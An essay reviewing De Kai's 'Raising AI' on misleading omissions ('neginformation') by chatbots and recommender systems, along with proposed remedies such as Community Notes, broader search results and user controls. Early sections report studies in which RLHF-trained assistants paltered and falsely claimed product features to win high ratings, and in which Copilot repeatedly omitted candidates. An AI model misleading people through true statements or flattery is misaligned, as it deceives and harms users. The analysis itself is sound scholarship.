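An AI system's answers can be accurate but incomplete. In *Who Controls Information Now?*, an interview by Poursafir (2026), the media researcher Joanne Kuai describes testing Copilot in several languages during Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Its German answers tended to contain fewer factual mistakes, but she warns that fewer mistakes did not mean less bias, because Copilot sometimes repeatedly left out the same candidates or viewpoints, which she calls "quiet distortion".

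Some evidence also suggests that training chatbots to please people makes them more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In a simulated shop, an assistant had information about the products while the customer could see only the prices. After this training, top ratings for the assistant rose by 48% and paltering, or misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%. Paltering also harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

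This looks a lot like De Kai's courtesy bias, but the models were small ones from Meta's Llama family, and paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two broader tests. Outright falsehoods increased too. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 12% to 68%. Another language model labelled the answers, and human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than chance about what counted as misleading.

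Newer models may invent less information without omitting less. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers checked AI answers about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, but both omitted details, and the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones. This is one specialized test, and the omitted details may not all have been crucial, but it supports De Kai's point that checking for falsehoods won't find omissions.

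Others are more positive about AI summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred them to human ones and found fewer hallucinations in them, though readers can't easily penalize a summary for omitting something they don't know about. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a stronger counterexample. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged false claims more often. A chatbot can put the missing context in its first sentence, while a list of links leaves the reader to find it, so generative AI doesn't always hide more context than a search engine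 does.

### The biases De Kai says AI exploits

Besides the fundamental attribution error, De Kai lists many cognitive biases that he thinks make omissions powerful. One is compassion fade, the tendency to feel more for a few identifiable victims than for many anonymous ones. It would lead viewers of the beating video to feel more for the two people on the ground than for the crowd they had shot at. Another is the Semmelweis reflex, the tendency to reject new evidence that contradicts an established view.

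On the Secure Talk Podcast, De Kai used the phrase "war on drugs" to explain how a frame can hide a question. Once people think of drug policy as a war, they want to win it and don't think to ask who the enemy is or how it could be defeated. Belief perseverance then keeps the frame in place. The example is a good one, but it illustrates how people think more than how AI affects them, because American politicians popularized the phrase decades before recommender systems existed.

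De Kai adds that when someone challenges the frame, a backfire effect "often kicks in" and people hold their view more firmly. This is one of the weakest parts of his account. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) made the effect famous by finding that a correction strengthened some conservatives' belief that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. But Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. People may well change their minds too little, but they usually move towards the evidence, so showing viewers the missing 20 seconds should help.

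De Kai's figure for overconfidence is also doubtful. He said in his TEDx talk that people who rate something as 99% certain are wrong about 40% of the time, and gave no source. Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases gives the same two numbers, but only for "certain types of questions". That limit matters because people who are 99% sure of their own phone number are not wrong 40% of the time. If this is the finding De Kai had in mind, he passed it on in good faith but without crucial context, which makes his claim neginformation.

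In Chapter 12, De Kai introduces one bias after another with "AIs can predict", but a recommender system predicts behaviour, such as whether a user will click, keep watching or scroll past. If similar users keep watching clips with two identifiable victims, the system scores such clips higher, and so exploits compassion fade without needing any concept of it. De Kai probably means this when he says in the talk that AIs do all this "unconsciously", and the claim is plausible for biases that affect clicks.

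It is less plausible for some of his other examples. He writes that AIs can predict that people won't revise their beliefs enough after seeing new evidence, but a platform mostly records what people do, which is a poor guide to how sure they are. He also imagines an AI choosing what to leave out to suit each viewer's loyalties. A recommender system can do that only if someone has uploaded several accounts of the same event.

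A chatbot could write a different version for each user, and Liang and colleagues found limited evidence of this. When they added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, paltering by one model, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 0% to 19%. To test a feed, a researcher could upload the long and short versions of one video and see whether the system sends each viewer the one that favours their side. De Kai reports no such test.

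## What De Kai proposes and whether it would work

De Kai would keep algorithmic censors but have them leave out less of what matters. He assigns some remedies to companies and regulators, but the one he stresses most is for users to carry out.

### How much unwelcome material to show

In Chapter 13 of *Raising AI*, De Kai imagines someone searching for "climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese". The software could return 100 items that seem to support the claim, or it could mix in some that dispute it. Almost everyone he asks wants some balance. When he asks whether the split should be 50/50, 80/20 or even 0/100, people freeze, and if he presses them their answers are "all over the map". He thinks the public should debate the question, because engineers already deal with it every day and few others do.

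He changes the search to "the Earth is flat", and then to claims that the Holocaust or the Nanjing Massacre never happened. Many people now want to change their answer, and De Kai suggests that the right proportion may depend on the subject.

A variation on the earlier policing example supports him. Suppose that eight of the ten independent reports favour the policy and two don't, and that each still shifts the odds by 2 to 1. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten should reach

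2⁸ × (1/2)² = 64

or 64 to 1, which is about 98%. A feed that insisted on equal balance and showed two reports from each side would leave the reader at 50%. The balanced feed would itself be a partial truth.

There is good evidence that people will accept some material they didn't ask for. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how narrow search terms affect people's beliefs. Prompting people to correct for narrow searches themselves did little. But when the researchers built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader results, people became more willing to revise their beliefs. They also rated the broader results just as useful and relevant, according to Scientific American.

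Briefly mentioning the other side doesn't seem to be enough. Tulane University, where Leung works, reports that AI answers often did this, yet users still became more convinced of whatever their query had implied. Leung told Biz New Orleans, in *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, that the team needs to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content. This is the problem with the Holocaust search, where broader results could include Holocaust denial.

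### Who decides what is crucial

De Kai would have the software apply standards instead of a fixed proportion. He lists empirical verifiability, statistical significance, logical consistency, explicit assumptions, absence of fallacies, expert consensus and "crucial context not omitted". He traces these to the Enlightenment and contrasts them with popularity, which he says can amount to "intellectual bullying". His complaint about popularity has some experimental support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which combining engagement rewards with personalization had this effect.

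Choosing a replacement for popularity is harder. The standard "crucial context not omitted" restates the problem, because someone still has to judge which context is crucial. The other standards can conflict with each other, as when a careful new study contradicts the expert consensus.

De Kai makes much the same objection to other people's rules. In *Chasing the Mirage of "Ethical" AI*, an article adapted from the book, he calls a rule-based constitution for AI "a pipe dream", partly because principles constantly conflict and the number of possible contradictions explodes once there are more than three or four. His own list has seven standards, which makes 21 pairs that could conflict. He could reply that he wants AI to learn these standards from examples, not to have them hardwired, but whoever chose the examples would run into the same conflicts.

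There is also a free-speech objection. AllSides' *The Crusade Against 'Malinformation' Explicitly Targets Inconvenient Truths* excerpts a column arguing that "malinformation" is "in the eye of the beholder" and often just means facts that officials find inconvenient, such as accurate reports of vaccine side effects. The columnist had earlier accused the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of exaggerating the evidence for mask mandates, and Facebook attached a warning to that piece saying it was "missing context" and "could mislead people".

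Neginformation is even more open to this objection, because nobody has to show that the sharer meant harm. A government or company could call almost any unwelcome fact a partial truth. The objection applies strongly to hiding true posts but much less to adding context to them. Facebook could have left the story about the doctor's death where it was and added the usual death rate for comparison. De Kai mostly writes about what AI should hide, which makes his proposal sound more like censorship than it needs to.

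### Letting users add the context

X already adds context in this way through Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Two of the system's builders, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, explained it at TED (2026), where Baxter said that many of the best notes add context to posts that are "correct but otherwise misleading". Readers of neginformation need this kind of context.

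The software learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In a simplified version, it explains each rating as

rating = h + v × p

where p is the rater's viewpoint (−1 for left, +1 for right), v is the note's slant, and h is how helpful the note is after allowing for slant. Suppose that 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. Everyone on the left likes a partisan note and nobody on the right does, while 70% of each group likes a more even-handed note. A simple vote would put the partisan note ahead by 80% to 70%. The formula gives the partisan note h = 0.5 and v = −0.5, and the even-handed one h = 0.7 and v = 0, so the even-handed note wins.

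This is a clever way to avoid leaving the decision to the company or a panel of experts. Coleman said that X has no override button, even for posts by heads of state or by its owner, Elon Musk. According to Baxter, reposts fall by about half once a note appears, and outside researchers have found a similar drop. People also agree less with the post's main claims after reading the note, which is further evidence against the backfire effect.

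But notes usually take hours to appear, and many posts have reached most of their audience by then. People often delete a post after it gets a note, so few readers see some of the best notes. Coverage can also be poor. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in September 2026 that crowdsourced fact-checking on Instagram had covered just 3% of the false posts debunked by one fact-checking site. Coverage of misleading partial truths may be even worse, because a volunteer first has to notice that something is missing.

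X now lets AI systems draft notes for people to rate, and Coleman said the number of notes shown had doubled in four months. Faster drafting won't help when the two sides can't agree. If one side refuses to accept a crucial fact, an accurate note containing it may never appear.

### Written rules for chatbots

Nobody can attach a public note to a private chatbot answer, so avoiding misleading partial truths there depends largely on how developers train the model. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, has treated it as a kind of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing.

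These rules are very close to De Kai's idea of crucial context. They also weaken his "pipe dream" argument, since developers can use written principles to guide training without hardwiring them. But both rules are mainly about deliberate deception. A model may unintentionally leave the dose and the time limit out of a summary of a drug trial, and such an omission is closer to what De Kai means by neginformation. A written rule also doesn't show how a model behaves, particularly if other parts of its training reward it for pleasing people.

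### Making the criteria public

De Kai wants the criteria for hiding information to be "fully transparent". Technology companies reply that their algorithms are trade secrets. He accepts that this makes sense from "a narrow free-market perspective", but he compares balanced information to clean water and thinks society can't let companies control it in secret.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These rules are useful, but someone who learns that a feed favours predicted watch time still doesn't know what the feed left out. Community Notes is more open, because anyone can download the code and the ratings and check the results.

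Openness could also help people who want to game the system. Secrecy is a weak defence, since Caolan Robertson worked out what YouTube's software favoured without any published criteria. But publishing every detail would make it somewhat easier for others to do the same. Giving independent auditors access to the details might be better than publishing them all.

De Kai also favors legal pressure on AI companies. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, which predates the book, he said that companies should publish a list of their AI's possible unintended consequences alongside their privacy policies. If they later claim they didn't know, he said, "It is negligence and people should be liable for their negligence." Courts would still need to decide which omissions a careful company should have foreseen.

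### Teaching AI by clicking

In a passage quoted by Georgetown University, De Kai advises users to click more on "stories framed in contrasting perspectives" and to like or share "reasoned, fact-based, respectful discussions" instead of insults and trolling.

Clicking can change a person's own feed. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that used likes and other interactions to steer TikTok's recommendations towards chosen topics and sentiments. Haroon and colleagues had earlier audited YouTube using simulated users whose feeds leaned to one political side. When these users watched many videos from the other side, their recommendations became close to evenly split.

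Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's own controls. Their simulated users watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then tried to remove the resulting recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of them from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. In a survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed.

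Real users also have to keep correcting their feeds. After finishing one long video, a person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) had to mark related posts as "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Others talked loudly about a topic, hoping the app would overhear. These people were trying to shape their feeds, which most of us don't do when scrolling casually.

Better controls don't guarantee a more varied feed. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, gave 51 people a news recommender with sliders for their interests and political leanings on 11 topics. Another 51 could only vote articles up or down. The sliders fed into the score for each article:

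score = λ × P(upvote) + (1 − λ) × (topic match + stance match) / 2

Here λ sets the weight of the predicted upvote, and the two matches measure how closely the article fits the user's slider settings. Every part of the score rewards giving users what they have asked for or already like, rather than showing them something they have missed.

The sliders made people more aware that they were in a filter bubble. People who began with extreme articles were more likely to move towards the centre if they had sliders, but some who began with moderate articles moved towards the extremes. Both groups ended up with less politically diverse news. This can happen because someone who sets every slider to the middle will get centrist articles, not a mixture of left and right. The study was small and its participants volunteered through a website for paid online tasks, but its findings are a problem for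 any plan that relies on users choosing variety.

It is also unclear how much contrasting material helps once people see it. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook showed users less from like-minded sources, with no effect on polarization. In another, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarized. Stray and colleagues also tested rankers themselves, including one that filled up to 15% of each feed with news from 95 credible and politically varied sources. It reduced hostility between the parties a little, but they found no significant improvement in users' knowledge of the news. That is disappointing for De Kai, since supplying missing context is meant to leave people better informed.

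### Who the parents are

The reviewer who objected to De Kai's passage about Zuckerberg and Bezos thinks De Kai is wrong to treat users as an AI system's parents. Children also copy their classmates and neighbours, but that doesn't make those people their parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child and controls its early environment, and users can do neither for an AI system. In the reviewer's version, the engineers who train a model are its early parents, the companies that deploy it take over later, and users are the community it grows up in.

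The reviewer also tried to follow the book's call to action. De Kai compares technology companies to schools and urges readers to form something like parent-teacher associations. Ten months after publication, the web address he gave for getting involved led only to a sign-up page for his newsletter, which didn't mention any such associations.

De Kai holds companies and regulators responsible too. In Chapter 13 he calls for "healthy regulations" and says that companies need guidance from society on what their systems should show. But he told his Georgetown audience that his work with regulators and companies "doesn't change the fact that we're the parental role models". He argues that AI learns from people's behaviour whatever the law requires.

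Users have real influence over what the system promotes when they act together, but De Kai offers no working way to organize them. Suppose a misleading clip keeps 60% of a million viewers watching. If one of those watching scrolls past instead, the rate falls by 0.0001 percentage points, which makes no practical difference to anyone else's feed. If 100,000 do, the rate falls to 50% and the system may well promote the clip less.

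Even if large numbers of people changed what they clicked on, the system's objective would still be to hold their attention. If everyone began to prefer respectful posts, the software would select the respectful posts that held their attention longest, whether or not those posts left anything out. The experiments also support the reviewer's view, since Leung and Urminsky found that prompting users had little effect and changing the software had much more.

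De Kai told the Georgetown audience that this is the last generation of humans who will parent AIs, because later AIs will learn mainly from other AIs "in the labs". If he is right, influence over AI will shift even further from ordinary users to the people who run those labs.

The metaphor can still improve how people behave towards one another. In Mindplex's *We are the training data* (2025), a sympathetic reviewer resolved to stop impulsively liking posts that could do harm if amplified, even factually correct ones. If Uncle Mike did the same, his family would see fewer misleading clips, even if no AI learned from him. This is a good reason to share more carefully, but it doesn't make Mike responsible for how YouTube works.

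### AI as a translator between groups

De Kai's most hopeful proposal, which draws on his work on translation, is for AI to help people switch quickly between partly true perspectives, much as Google Maps helps him find his way. He calls this the "translation mindset". On the Secure Talk Podcast, he retold the parable of the blind men and the elephant to show such perspectives. One man feels a leg and thinks of a tree, while another feels the trunk and thinks of a snake.

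In the book's preface, published online as *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, De Kai describes the aim as "cultural translation". The software would help people understand how another group frames an issue. This means deliberately thinking from someone else's point of view, which he distinguishes from feeling sorry for the group or wincing at its pain. The effort is tiring, and people with urgent problems of their own may not have the energy for it.

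This could work well against neginformation, because the other side often has the missing context. If a viewer of the beating video asked how the crowd's friends saw the event, the answer would presumably include the shooting. But both groups can be wrong, or leave out the same awkward fact. An AI that faithfully explained each side's view would then pass on two misleading accounts. It would have to check the facts as well as translate, which again raises the question of who decides which facts are crucial.

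The closest large test is again the one by Stray and colleagues. One of their rankers replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal taking a typically conservative position. Another chose posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable. Neither significantly reduced polarization on its own. All five rankers together narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the average increase in the United States over two and a half years. Trust in other people also rose slightly, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, which De Kai most wants AI to increase.

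The rankers only changed which posts people saw, whereas De Kai's translator would explain other people's points of view, so they may have been a poor test of his idea. A fair trial would give some people the translator and others an ordinary chatbot, and check whether the first group could describe their opponents' views more accurately and had learned the facts that their own side tends to leave out. De Kai has recently founded an Empathetic AI Institute, according to *De Kai*, a biography on the website of Videotage, a Hong Kong arts organization.
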